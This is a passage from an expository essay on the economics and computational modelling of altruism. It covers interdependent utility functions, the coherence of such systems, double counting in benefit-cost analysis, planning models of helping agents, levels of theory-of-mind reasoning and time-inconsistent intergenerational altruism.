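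In larger groups, the loop does change choices. Suppose a woman puts a weight of 0.5 on her husband's total utility, and he puts 0.5 on his brother's. She will give up to 25 cents to bring the brother a dollar, even if she doesn't care about him directly. Or suppose three friends each put 0.25 on the total utility of each of the others. Each will trade off payoffs as if they put a weight of one third on each friend's own payoff, because a gain to one friend also pleases the other.

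### Any number of people

With more people it is easier to stack the equations. Let x be the list of own payoffs, U the list of total utilities and A the table of weights, with zeros on its diagonal. Then U = x + AU, and solving for U gives

$$U = (I - A)^{-1}x$$

where I is the identity matrix. For Ana and Dan this is

$$\begin{pmatrix} U_A \\ U_D \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4/3 & 2/3 \\ 2/3 & 4/3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

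The inverse of I − A is the sum of the series I + A + A² + A³ + ..., provided the series converges. The term I represents people's own payoffs, A their pleasure in each other's payoffs, A² their pleasure in that pleasure, and each later term a further, weaker round of this effect.

Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, showed that systems of this kind behave well when the matrix I − A has a dominant diagonal. If no weight is negative, this means that we can choose units of utility in which each person's weights on everyone else add up to less than 1. For two people, the condition is ab < 1, so Ana's weight on Dan can be 1.5 if his weight on her is 0.5. Unlike the individual weights, the product ab doesn't depend on the units of utility, because a change of unit that doubles Ana's weight on Dan halves his weight on her.

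The condition gets stricter as the group grows. Six friends who each put a weight of 0.2 on each of the other five are at the limit. In a town of 10,001 people who all care about one another equally, each weight has to be below 0.0001. Bergstrom also extended the theory to infinitely many people, which matters for altruism between generations.

These limits apply only to weights on total utility. An agent can put a weight of 1, or even 2, on every neighbour's *own* payoff without causing any mathematical problems.

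### When the loop has no sensible answer

In 1983, the economist David Pearce gave an example in which two people, say Ana and Dan, each have a utility equal to 1 plus the other's. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions, because Ana's utility would have to be 2 more than itself.

Other systems have more than one solution. Vásquez and Weretka (2020), in *Affective empathy in non-cooperative games*, treat interdependent utilities as a model of emotional contagion, in which people catch each other's moods. In one of their examples, each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Both can be at 0 or both can be at 1, like a couple who could be either miserable together or happy together. The solution at 0 is unstable under Bergstrom's delayed adjustment, though. If both start at 0.01, they move to 0.1, then to 0.32 and 0.56, and on towards 1.

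Weights of 2 give a single solution, but an absurd one. With the same own payoffs as before, 6 and 3, the equations put Ana at −4 and Dan at −5. If Ana's own payoff rises from 6 to 7, both of them end up lower, at about −4.3 and −5.7. The general solution for Ana is

$$U_A = -\frac{x_A + 2x_D}{3}$$

so any increase in either person's own payoff lowers both utilities, although the original equations describe two people who enjoy their own payoffs and adore each other. Pearce compared this with what would happen step by step. If Ana's own payoff fell by 1, her utility would at first fall by 1, Dan's would then fall by 2, hers would fall by another 4, and the spiral would never stop. The formula, by contrast, has them both ending up better off.

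Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, use the word "coherent" for systems that avoid all these problems. Let f(u) be the list of utilities that comes out of the equations when the list u goes in, and let ‖u‖ be the largest entry of u, ignoring signs. A system is coherent if it meets two requirements for every combination of actions that the agents might take:

- There is some bound B such that ‖f(u)‖ < ‖u‖ whenever ‖u‖ > B. Very large utilities, whether good or bad, shrink when they go through the equations.
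- Exactly one list of utilities satisfies f(u) = u.

Ana and Dan's original system passes because any list with an entry above 12 or below -12 shrinks. The square-root system satisfies the bound but has two solutions. The system with weights of 2 has one solution but breaks the bound. Pearce's "1 plus the other's" has no solution and also breaks the bound. Weights that satisfy Bergstrom's condition always give a coherent system, though the units may have to be changed first.

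Requiring coherence is reasonable when a modeller needs one utility for each outcome, but people's feelings may not meet that requirement. Couples seem to get stuck in shared moods, for example. Vásquez and Weretka work with systems that aren't coherent by defining a kind of equilibrium that allows for more than one emotional state.

### Love, hate and efficiency

Agents who choose separately often reach a result that all of them dislike. In economics, a set of actions, one for each agent, is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing only their own action. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other available outcome is better for somebody and worse for nobody. A Nash equilibrium need not be Pareto optimal.

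Ray and Vohra study games in which each player's utility depends on the player's own action $s_i$ and on the *utilities* of the others, but not directly on what the others do:

$$u_i = f_i(s_i, u_{-i})$$

They call such a game a "game of love and hate" if it is coherent, if it remains coherent when some players' utilities are held fixed, and if each utility changes continuously with the others'. They prove that every equilibrium of such a game is Pareto optimal, whether the players love each other, hate each other or do some of both. If there is only love, a single outcome is best for everyone, and every equilibrium gives the players the utilities of that outcome.

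The result is less surprising if we look at small changes. At an equilibrium with smooth utilities, each player's utility is at a peak with respect to their own action, so a slight change in that action barely changes their utility. The action affects other players only through that utility, so the slight change barely affects them either. This isn't a proof, because it covers only small changes and smooth functions.

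The proof starts from a lemma about naive reasoning. A naive player considering a new action assumes, usually wrongly, that everyone else's utility will stay the same. In a coherent game, a change of action raises the player's total utility if and only if it seems to on this assumption. With weights of 0.5, for example, an action that adds 1 to Ana's own payoff raises her total utility by 4/3, once the players' effects on each other's utility are included. With weights of 2, the game is not coherent, and the same action lowers her total utility by 1/3.

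The prisoner's dilemma shows how the lemma leads to the theorem, and why the game is not a counterexample. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, but both players prefer mutual cooperation. We can try to write the game in the required form by treating each player's utility as a response to the other's. A cooperator then has a utility of 3 when the other player has 3, and 1 when the other player has 4.

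If the other player's utility were 2, a cooperator's utility would be at most 2. This is because mutual defection is an equilibrium, so switching to cooperation doesn't pay, and by the lemma it doesn't seem to pay to a naive player either. If the other's utility were extremely low, however, the bound would keep the cooperator's utility above it. Since the cooperator's utility varies continuously with the other's, the two must be equal at some number e no greater than 2. Both equations are then satisfied if two cooperators each have a utility of e, and also if they each have 3. The system has two solutions for mutual cooperation, so it isn't coherent.

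The general argument has the same outline. If all the players preferred some other outcome to the equilibrium, the actions that produce that outcome would also have a second, lower solution, but coherence allows only one. With three or more players, Ray and Vohra have to remove players one group at a time and repeat the argument on the rest, so the smaller groups must be coherent too.

They also construct a coherent version of the prisoner's dilemma by allowing discontinuous utility functions. A defector's utility falls steadily to 0 as the other player's rises to 3, then jumps back to 3. It is hard to think of a feeling that works like this, which supports the intuition that players in a prisoner's dilemma react to what the other does rather than to how happy the other is.

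The theorem needs its coherence condition, as an example with two enemies shows. Hatfield and McCoy each enjoy whiskey, up to one unit, and each puts a weight of −2 on the other's utility. The equations for their utilities have a single solution, but the weights violate the coherence bound. In the only equilibrium, neither man drinks and both have a utility of 0, although each would have a utility of 1/3 if both drank a full unit. At weights of −0.5 the system is coherent, both men drink, and no other outcome would give both a higher utility.

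The theorem applies only to games of love and hate, which Ray and Vohra don't claim are common, so it covers less helping than it may seem to. When Ana gives a stranger $3, her action changes the stranger's own payoff directly, so the dictator game as normally written is not a game of love and hate. A prisoner's dilemma played for money between two friends who put a weight of 0.25 on each other's total utility isn't one either. Leaving out the common denominator, a friend facing a cooperator gets 4.25 from defecting and 3.75 from cooperating, and a friend facing a defector gets 2.5 from defecting and 2 from cooperating. Both friends therefore defect, though both would have been happier if they had cooperated.

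The theorem narrows a worry about individual freedom. Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that letting people decide their own private affairs can lead to an outcome everyone likes less than some alternative. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would rather read it than let the libertine enjoy it, and the libertine would rather have the prude read it than read it himself. If each decides only whether to read it himself, the libertine reads it, though both would prefer that the prude read it. Their concern is paternalistic because each cares about what the other reads. Under the theorem's conditions, people who care only about each other's total utility cannot get into this position.

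### Whose gains should be added up?

Ana's and Dan's own payoffs add up to 9, but their total utilities add up to 18. Each unit of own payoff adds 4/3 to its owner's total utility and 2/3 to the friend's, so the larger sum counts every unit twice and does not reflect any extra goods produced by their friendship. This double counting is harmless if we only want to know which outcomes Ana and Dan prefer, but it can mislead anyone who adds up people's valuations to make a decision.

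Benefit–cost analysis is a standard way of judging public projects. The analyst adds up what each person would pay to have the project and compares the sum with the cost. If people are selfish and the sum is larger, there is some way to share the cost that leaves everyone better off.

Counting what friends would pay for each other's gains can make a project look worthwhile when it would leave both worse off. Suppose a project costs 8 and would bring Ana and Dan 3 each. Each would pay 3 for their own gain and another 1.5 for the friend's. These altruistic valuations total 9, which is more than the cost. But if they split the cost equally, each pays 4 for a gain of 3, a loss of 1. Each also loses 0.5 because the friend has lost 1, which brings the direct loss to 1.5. The loss rises to 2 when we include the repeated effects of each friend's utility on the other's.

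The sum of 9 includes Ana's pleasure at what Dan gets but leaves out her regret at what he pays. If we count both, the benefits come to 9 and the costs to 12. Concern for the other multiplies both benefits and costs by 1.5, so the costs still exceed the benefits, as they do in the private figures of 8 and 6. However Ana and Dan divide the bill, their own payoffs together fall by 2, and at least one of them must end up with a lower total utility.

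Bergstrom (2006), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, concluded that, in general, an analyst should add up private valuations if people's concern for others respects those others' private preferences. Including the value people place on benefits to others can make the total much larger. Bergstrom cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, whose respondents would pay on average about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

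A project that passes the private test can always make everybody better off, but some projects that fail it can too. Suppose a donor has $100 and a selfish friend has $10, and the donor's utility is the logarithm of their own money plus half the logarithm of the friend's. A project that costs the donor $20 and is worth $15 to the friend fails the private test by $5, yet it raises the donor's utility from 5.76 to 5.99. Giving the friend the $20 would raise it further, to 6.08. To exclude gains that a gift could produce, Bergstrom starts from situations in which no transfer of money would please everybody. Even then, a large project can fail the private test and still benefit everyone. Under standard assumptions about diminishing returns, however, private valuations are enough to determine the direction of change. If people's private valuations of slightly more of a public good add up to less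 than its cost, no increase of any size can make some people better off and nobody worse off.

The argument holds only if the concern is nonpaternalistic. Suppose the project makes Ana and Dan safer, and each cares about the other's safety but not the other's money. Each then gains 3 + 1.5 and pays 4, so both are better off by 0.5, and 9 is the right sum. Michael Jones-Lee, whose work Bergstrom discusses, found that when people's concern focuses on others' safety, the right figure can lie between the private sum and the altruistic one.

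Paul Milgrom had also argued for private valuations, in a 1993 critique of surveys that ask people what they would pay for public goods such as wildlife. Several environmental economists at the conference where he presented it found this hard to accept, and Michael Hanemann replied that a valuation with an altruistic motive is as legitimate as any other. That doesn't answer the arithmetic above. The private test drops the altruistic part of the benefit because an equal proportion of the cost drops out with it, not because altruism is illegitimate. Hanemann's reply is stronger where no other person's private welfare is at stake. If someone wants the whooping crane to survive but never expects to see one, there is no other person whose tax bill could cancel the benefit.

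Part of the problem is how analysts ask people what they would pay. In Bergstrom's main example, Alice and Bob are considering a larger apartment with a study for her and a lounge for him. Each values their own room at $100 a month and the other's at $50. If an analyst asks how much each would pay for the apartment, both will say $150, and the analyst will approve a rent increase of up to $300. If the analyst asks for the most each would pay when the other has to pay the same, both will say $100, which gives the correct limit of $200.

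Children need separate treatment because they don't pay for anything. A study of Taiwanese mothers, which Bergstrom mentions in the EPA proceedings, found that they would pay about $57 on average to spare a child a cold and about $37 to avoid one themselves. If a single parent controls the budget, the parent's answer already reflects the child's welfare, and adding the child's own valuation would approve projects that cost some parents more than the projects are worth to them. Two parents who agree on how to spend the family's money would each give the same answer for the whole household, so an analyst should count that answer only once.

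### Being loved and being counted

The weights in these examples were usually equal, which raises everybody's importance by the same proportion, but affection is often uneven. If Ana puts 0.5 on Dan and he puts nothing on her, their total utilities add up to $x_A + 1.5\,x_D$. A decision that maximises this sum treats a dollar for Dan as worth one and a half times a dollar for Ana, because she cares about him and he doesn't care about her. Any couple who choose together have to decide whether to add up their own payoffs or their total utilities. David Bell and Ralph Keeney's 2009 chapter *Altruistic Utility Functions for Joint Decisions* studies this kind of joint choice.

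The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this an argument about equality in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He separated personal preferences, about what one enjoys or has oneself, from external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a town can build a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty residents want to swim, fifty want to see plays, and twenty will use neither but admire swimmers. If the town counts all these preferences, the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin considered this double counting, since swimmers benefit from their own preferences and from their admirers' goodwill. Counting this way would also disadvantage a despised minority because other people wish it ill. Utilitarianism appeals to many people because it counts everyone equally, and on Dworkin's view it loses that appeal if a person's share depends on how much others like them.

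H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that nobody in the town votes twice. The swimmer and the admirer each have one preference, and ignoring the admirer's would mean counting one person too few. Hart is right about the vote, but counting both preferences still gives the swimmers a larger claim on the town's money than equally keen theatregoers have. John Harsanyi at first wanted to exclude only malicious preferences, but later agreed with Dworkin that benevolent ones should go too, because counting them favours people with many friends. Even if a public decision excludes Ana's affection for Dan, she can still give him part of her own share.

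Identifying external preferences is harder. A father who cannot sleep because his daughter is ill wants her to recover for her own sake, but also so that he can sleep. Dworkin accepted that a political process could rarely separate external preferences from personal ones, so he favoured individual rights that protect people from decisions in which others' external preferences are likely to be decisive.

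*Citizen preferences and BCA*, a newer proposal, keeps altruism in the sum but changes the position from which people state their valuations. It extends Bergstrom's model by using what people would pay from behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing which member of society they will be. Someone who might turn out to be either Ana or Dan has a reason to consider both shares of the bill. The model gives each person's preferences equal weight, includes their views about distribution, and still identifies projects that could benefit everyone.

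## How does concern for another become a plan of action?

A helper who puts a weight of 0.5 on a friend's welfare still has to work out what to do. The friend may need a push up a hill, a clear path or room to get past. Ullman and colleagues handle all such cases by including the recipient's rewards in the helper's own reward function and using a planner to find the helper's actions.

Ullman and colleagues set their model in a maze with a flower and a tree. Small agents want to reach one of the two. Large agents can shift boulders and push small agents around, and some of them want to help or hinder a small agent. Writing w for the helper's weight on the recipient, the helper's reward at each step is

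$$R_{\text{helper}} = w \times \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{recipient}}\right] - \text{cost of the helper's action}$$

The expectation averages over the recipient's possible moves. The recipient's reward already subtracts its own effort, so the helper gains from sparing it a walk as well as from getting it to the flower. An agent helps if it puts a positive weight on the recipient's reward and hinders if the weight is negative. Small agents care only about the flower or the tree, so the feedback loop between two people's total utilities doesn't arise.

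The formula does not label any action as help. Suppose a large agent blocks a corridor, forcing a small one to take four extra steps at a cost of 1 each. Stepping aside costs the large agent 1, so it does so if its weight on the small agent's utility is above 0.25. Pushing can be worthwhile for a different reason. A small agent's moves fail 40% of the time, so each square of progress costs it 1.67 on average, whereas a large agent's moves never fail. The large agent can push the small one forward a square at a cost of 1, which is worthwhile at any weight above about 0.6. In one scenario, the large agent moves a boulder out of the way, pushes the small agent onto the flower and leaves it there.

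In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025) call helping a second-order goal because the helper's utility function contains the recipient's. They contrast it with first-order goals such as giving, where the aim is to hand something over. An agent whose goal is to give cake will offer it even to someone who has just eaten, while a helper will look for something else that would benefit that person.

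### The boulder

Suppose the recipient's goal is worth 10 and each of its steps costs 1. A boulder blocks the direct path, so the goal is six steps away. Without the boulder it would be two steps away, and the helper can shift the boulder with one heave, at a cost of 2. For now, there is no discounting, standing still is free and the recipient never stumbles. The helper's computation has five steps:

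1. It solves the recipient's planning problem. The recipient's value is 10 − 6 = 4 with the boulder in place and 10 − 2 = 8 with the boulder gone.
2. It predicts the recipient's actions from these values. The recipient will walk round the boulder if it is there and go straight on if it isn't.
3. It folds the prediction into its own transition function, so that the recipient becomes a moving part of the world, like a river or a set of traffic lights.
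4. It computes the values of its own actions. Doing nothing is worth 4w, and moving the boulder is worth 8w − 2.
5. It chooses. Moving the boulder saves the recipient 4, so it is the better action if 4w is greater than 2, which means a weight above 0.5.

In symbols, the third step is

$$T_{\text{helper}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} P(s' \mid s, a, b)\,P(b \mid s)$$

where a is the helper's action, b is the recipient's, and s and s′ are the present and next states. The helper then has an ordinary MDP and can solve it by the usual methods.

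The same arithmetic applies to hindering. When the path is clear, an agent that would lose 2 units of utility by rolling the boulder into it will do so if the weight it gives the other agent's utility is below −0.5.

Ullman and colleagues' agents choose by the softmax rule, so the probability of helping rises gradually with the helper's weight on the recipient's utility and passes one half at the threshold. With β = 2, a helper with a weight of 0.6 moves the boulder about 69% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.4 moves it about 31% of the time. The helper's prediction of what the recipient will do matters as much as the weight. If an absent-minded recipient takes the new path only half the time, moving the boulder saves it 2 on average, and the helper needs a weight above 1 to be more likely than not to move it.

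In the first three steps the helper learns what the recipient needs, but this knowledge affects its choice only through the weight it puts on that need. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, showed this with a small simulated agent that has one item of food and a hungrier partner. An agent that could read its partner's energy level but put no weight on it ate the food, as did an agent that couldn't see the partner. The agent passed the food over once the weight exceeded about 0.91. Sanyal acknowledges that the result at zero weight follows from the design, because the partner's state can affect the agent's score only through the weight. Sanyal adds the partner's distress to the agent's own, rather than including a separate term for the partner's welfare, and argues that this is more than a relabelled reward. This design may be a better model of how feelings work,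 but in both designs the agent helps once a number multiplying the partner's need is large enough.

### Discounting and looking ahead

Discounting makes helping more attractive in the boulder example because help brings the recipient's reward of 10 forward by four steps. Suppose later rewards and costs shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step. The recipient's value is then 0.63 if it walks round and 6.2 if it goes straight on, so help is worth 5.57 instead of 4 without discounting, and the helper acts at any weight above 0.36. At Ullman and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 0.47.

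Discounting makes helping less worthwhile when the effort comes long before the benefit. If the recipient won't reach the boulder for another ten steps and the helper must move it now or not at all, the discounted saving falls to 1.94, and the helper must give the recipient a weight slightly above 1 to act. If the helper can wait, it will delay moving the boulder until the recipient is close.

Some planners look only a fixed number of steps ahead, which can make them undervalue or overvalue help. A helper that looks one step ahead never moves the boulder, since the recipient loses 1 on its first step by either route. A helper that looks five steps ahead moves it too readily, because within five steps the recipient gains a net 8 on the short route but loses 5 on the long route without yet arriving. Help therefore appears to be worth 13, and a weight of 0.16 is enough for the helper to move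 the boulder.

If the deadline is real and the goal disappears after five steps, a recipient that knows this will stay where it is unless the boulder moves, so help really is worth 8. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg use this kind of deadline in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, where the recipient has limited time to reach a star and gets part of the reward for finishing close to it.

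Sanyal also tested a longer task, in which the food is at one end of a corridor and the partner is at the other. The agent plans ten steps ahead and, with enough weight on the partner, fetches the food, carries it the length of the corridor and hands it over at step 9. A weight of 0.25 was enough when living and moving used little energy. When they used more, the agent didn't rescue its partner at any weight tested, up to 1. The harsher settings also changed how much energy the food provided, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of energy use, but it does show that a larger weight can't always make up for harsher conditions.

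Whether a helper acts also depends on how the recipient's reward changes with distance from the goal. A thirsty recipient has to reach a drinking fountain to benefit from it, but can enjoy a flower more and more as it gets closer. A helper that can push the recipient only halfway therefore has a reason to push it towards the flower but not towards the fountain. By the same logic, the helper does nothing if the recipient has no real chance of any reward even with help. Ullman and colleagues note that people often help in such cases, and suggest that a helper's utility might depend on the recipient's value function as well as on its rewards.

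### A helper with errands of its own

Ullman and colleagues give each large agent either a social goal or an object to reach. Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, let an agent have both:

$$R_{\text{helper}} = \text{reward from its own goal} + w \times \text{estimated reward of the recipient} - \text{cost of its action}$$

The helper must now also take into account how helping affects its own plans. If the boulder is three steps out of the helper's way, helping lowers the helper's utility by 5 instead of 2, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1.25. If the boulder also blocks the helper's own route, and moving it is the easiest way through, helping requires nothing extra. Even an agent that cares nothing for the recipient will then move the boulder, so moving it is poor evidence of concern.

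A small weight on each other's goals can be enough for two agents to trade favours. In *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2021), one robot's goal is to get an axe that is closer to the second robot, and the second's goal is to get a log that is closer to the first. When each also puts a small positive weight on the other's goal, they fetch each other's objects, meet and swap, although nobody programmed a rule for exchange. If one robot doesn't cooperate, the other does best to resume its own task.

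### A recipient who expects help

The recipient has so far planned as if the helper had no intentions. A recipient who expects help may do better by waiting at the boulder than by walking round it. Suppose that each step spent standing still lowers the recipient's utility by 0.1, and that the recipient thinks a helper may turn up after one step. Waiting is worth 7.9 if the helper comes and 3.9 if it doesn't, while setting off at once is worth 4. The recipient should therefore wait if the chance of help is above 1 in 40.

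Waiting can also determine whether the helper comes. Suppose the helper has a weight of 2 and is three steps from the boulder, so that moving it costs 5 in total. If the recipient sets off round the boulder, it will be halfway to the goal by the time the helper arrives, and the short route will no longer be any use to it. The helper therefore stays where it is. If the recipient waits, the helper's trip saves it 4, which is worth 8 to the helper, so the helper comes. Both outcomes are stable. A recipient who expects no help sets off and gets none, and a recipient who expects help waits and gets it. (A recipient who can count on help may also stop trying, which is a problem for longer-term plans.)

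*Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* describes a yellow robot that wants to water a tree and a red robot that is helping it by moving the watering can towards the tree. When the yellow robot can represent only what the red one wants for itself, it follows the red robot around without understanding what it is doing. When it can represent a wish to help, it works out where the red robot is heading and goes to meet it. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' experiments, a recipient that reasons about the helper can wait for it to move a box, and then reach a star in situations where a recipient that ignores the helper would fail.

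### Levels of reasoning

These differences come from how deeply each agent reasons about the other. Researchers number the levels, usually from zero:

- At level 0, an agent ignores the other's goals and treats the other as part of the surroundings. The recipient who sets off round the boulder is at this level.
- At level 1, an agent assumes that the other is at level 0 and plans accordingly. The helper in the boulder example predicts the walk round and moves the boulder.
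- At level 2, an agent assumes that the other is at level 1. The recipient expects the helper to act on its behalf, and waits.
- At level 3, an agent assumes that the other is at level 2. The helper expects the recipient to wait, and knows that the recipient is trying to read its intentions.

The numbering varies between papers. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) calls level 0 in this list a first-order policy.

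Agents could model each other's models without end, but modellers stop after a few levels, and Ullman and colleagues go no further than a helper who predicts a simple recipient. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) gives the theoretical reasons for stopping and defines planning models with a limited number of levels. No computer can finish calculating an infinitely nested belief, and even limited nesting soon requires a lot of computation. An agent that considers M possible models of the other at each level has to solve on the order of M to the power of the level planning problems, so ten models and three levels mean about a thousand. Self-reference is also a problem, because a perfectly rational agent would need a complete model of another agent that contains a complete model of the first. This leads to an impossibility result much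 like the one for the halting problem in computer science.

With a cut-off, an agent may fail to predict another that reasons more deeply. The helper treated the recipient as part of the transition function, but this is not always possible when the other agent is learning. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, studied agents who see only part of the state and hold beliefs about each other. They found no apparent way to treat changes in the other agent's beliefs as ordinary transitions, so they developed approximate methods.

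Reasoning more deeply about another agent's thinking doesn't always improve coordination. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) paired agents driven by large language models and fixed each agent's theory-of-mind level at 0, 1 or 2. In one task, two agents have to pass each other in a narrow grid, so one must briefly back away from its own goal. Agents one level apart finished in seven or eight steps on average, while agents at the same level, or two levels apart, almost always ran out of time at 30 steps. Both agents always received the same reward, so ill will didn't cause the failures. Two level-1 agents fail like two polite people in a corridor. Each expects the other to walk straight on, so both step aside and neither gets past.

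Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated agents at levels 0 to 4 that play the same game repeatedly and learn about each other. Reasoning beyond level 2 gave no advantage in a coordination game, although it helped in a competitive game of hide and seek. Pairs of level-2 agents coordinated well, whereas Mu and colleagues' level-2 pairs mostly failed. The difference seems to be that Devaine and colleagues' level-2 agents try to work out whether their partner is at level 0 or level 1, rather than assuming it is at level 1. In a matched pair, one agent comes to believe its partner is at level 0 and the other believes its partner is at level 1, so they no longer make the same move. Mu and colleagues' remedy is a similar adaptive agent, which records which level has best predicted its partner's moves and responds to that level's prediction.

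How deeply people reason when they help each other is uncertain. Mu and colleagues cite studies that put the usual limit at level 2, but Tejwani and colleagues say they don't know which level of their model corresponds to human inferences. Behaviour alone may not show how deeply someone reasons, because concern for others can lead to the same actions as deeper reasoning. Yoshida and colleagues simulated a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a less valuable rabbit alone. Shallow reasoners went for the rabbit and deep reasoners cooperated to catch the stag, but shallow reasoners with a suitable prosocial utility function behaved exactly like the deep ones.

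### Sharing the reward and being the one who helps

The helper in Ullman and colleagues' model is a pure altruist, meaning that it gains when the recipient gets to the flower, whoever made that possible. Suppose the recipient gains 8 from reaching the flower, the helper gives that gain a weight of 0.6, and the helper loses 2 if it moves the boulder itself. Its total for moving the boulder is then 0.6 × 8 − 2 = 2.8. If a passer-by moves the boulder, the helper's total is 4.8, so it would rather leave the job to the passer-by.

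An agent that helps for the warm glow needs a different reward function. The simplest would replace the weight with a bonus for the act itself. Suppose moving a boulder subtracts 2 from the agent's reward. With a bonus of 3 for clearing a path, the agent gains 1 by moving the boulder, and it will hurry to do so before the passer-by does. With a bonus of 5, it can gain 1 by rolling a boulder into an open path and then out again, which doesn't help the recipient. A helper that shares the recipient's rewards would never do this, because it would lose 4 without benefiting the recipient.

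A designer could base the bonus on how much better off the recipient is than it would have been without the agent. The agent would then earn nothing by creating an obstacle and removing it. But it would still prefer that no passer-by came to move the boulder, because it earns no bonus if the recipient would have been helped anyway.

Wanting to *appear* helpful is a separate motive. Wu and colleagues give their more sophisticated helpers two weights, one on the recipient's reward and one on how helpful the recipient believes the agent to be. The first can be negative while the second is positive. In one scenario, such an agent picks up a box as if to clear the way, then leaves it where it was, so the recipient has to turn back and runs out of time. This deception takes level-3 reasoning, because the agent has to predict what the recipient will conclude about its intentions. A level-1 helper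 has no reason to try to look helpful, because it assumes that the recipient isn't thinking about it.

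## Can an altruist's plan hold over time?

The helper at the boulder made its plan and carried it out itself. Other plans to help take decades, and the people who finish them are often not the ones who made them. A plan is time consistent if it looks best now and will still look best to whoever has to act on it later. An agent that discounts rewards by the same factor at every step, like the agents in the MDPs above, makes time-consistent plans, but a family whose members care about one another may not.

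### A grandmother, her son and his daughter

*A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2017) uses a family example to show that people with the same preferences can still disagree about bequests. A man is deciding how much to leave to his daughter, and his total utility includes his concern for her. His mother cares about his total utility, and so indirectly about the girl's welfare, but she also cares about her granddaughter directly. She therefore wants him to leave more than he does, although in his place she would leave exactly the same amount.

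Suppose each generation weights the total utility of the generation t steps later by g times a to the power t. Writing x for own payoffs, the grandmother's total utility is

$$U_0 = x_0 + g\,(aU_1 + a^2U_2 + a^3U_3 + \dots)$$

With a = 0.5 and g = 0.6, her direct weights on the next three generations' total utilities are 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075. Her weights on their *own payoffs* are different, because each payoff can reach her by several routes:

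- Her son's payoff reaches her only through his total utility, so its weight is 0.3.
- Her granddaughter's payoff has a direct weight of 0.15. It also raises the son's total utility by 0.3, of which the grandmother counts 0.3, adding 0.09. The total is 0.24.
- Her great-grandchild's payoff has a direct weight of 0.075, plus 0.045 through the granddaughter and 0.072 through the son. The total is 0.192.

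Now suppose the son can give up 1 unit of his payoff so that his daughter gets 2. The grandmother would lose 0.3 and gain 0.48, so she is in favour, but the son would lose 1 and gain only 0.6, so he refuses.

The weights 1, 0.3, 0.24 and 0.192 follow a simple pattern: a large drop after the present generation, then a fall of a fifth at every step. To derive it, let $W_0$ be the sum of all total utilities from generation 0 onwards, with weights 1, a, a² and so on, and let $W_1$ be the same sum starting from generation 1. Then

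$$U_0 = x_0 + ga\,W_1, \qquad W_0 = U_0 + aW_1 = x_0 + a(1+g)\,W_1$$

The equation for $W_0$ also holds one generation later, and one after that. Using it repeatedly turns $W_0$ into a sum of own payoffs that shrinks by a factor δ = a(1 + g) per generation. Substituting the matching sum for $W_1$ into the equation for $U_0$ gives

$$U_0 = x_0 + \beta\,(\delta x_1 + \delta^2 x_2 + \delta^3 x_3 + \dots), \qquad \beta = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

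Here β is 0.375 and δ is 0.8. For the sums to stay finite, g must be below (1 − a)/a, which is 1 in this example. (A similar limit kept mutual concern between friends coherent.)

Economists call this formula quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to describe generations whose altruism is imperfect, and many economists have since used it to model a single person's impatience. Phelps and Pollak thought of β = 1 as perfect altruism. Galperti and Strulovici reverse this reading, because with β = 1 each generation cares directly only about its own children's total utility, and about later descendants only because the children do. The weights are then 1, δ, δ² and so on, and the grandmother agrees with her son's choice of bequest.

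The general result doesn't depend on the linear formula. If all generations have the same preferences, and these depend on their own payoff and their descendants' total utilities, then their plans are time consistent only if each generation cares directly about the next one alone. This result depends on the assumption that preferences are the same. A son who put a weight of 0.8 on his daughter's payoff would satisfy his mother, but he would then be more generous than she is. Galperti and Strulovici defend the assumption partly by arguing that people know little about those who will live long after them, and may use their own preferences as the best guess. If they are right, inconsistency between generations is normal and is weaker evidence of irrationality than economists usually assume, which weakens one argument for overriding people's choices.

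The inconsistency can also run in the other direction. *Future-biased intergenerational altruism* (Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders, 2017) studies overlapping generations that care about their parents as well as their children, and finds that their impatience increases with time. Caring about one's elders has odd effects even in a family of three generations. Suppose a grandmother puts a weight of 0.5 on her son's total utility and 0.25 on her granddaughter's, and the son puts 0.5 on his daughter's. If nobody cares about their elders, the grandmother gives the son's and granddaughter's payoffs a weight of 0.5 each, relative to her own. If the younger two also care about their elders, with the same weights, those figures rise to about 0.83 and 0.67. Her own payoff now also makes her family happy, but it counts for relatively less because the extra links between son and granddaughter favour the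 younger two.

A single donor can be inconsistent for other reasons. In *Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) found that about 30% of people agreed to give $5 to charity that day, and that giving rose by half when the payment was a week away. They argue that the usual models of self-control can't account for this, and explain it by warm glow and concern for one's image. A gap between promised and actual generosity therefore doesn't show that the donor has the grandmother's kind of concern.

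### Plans that later generations will keep

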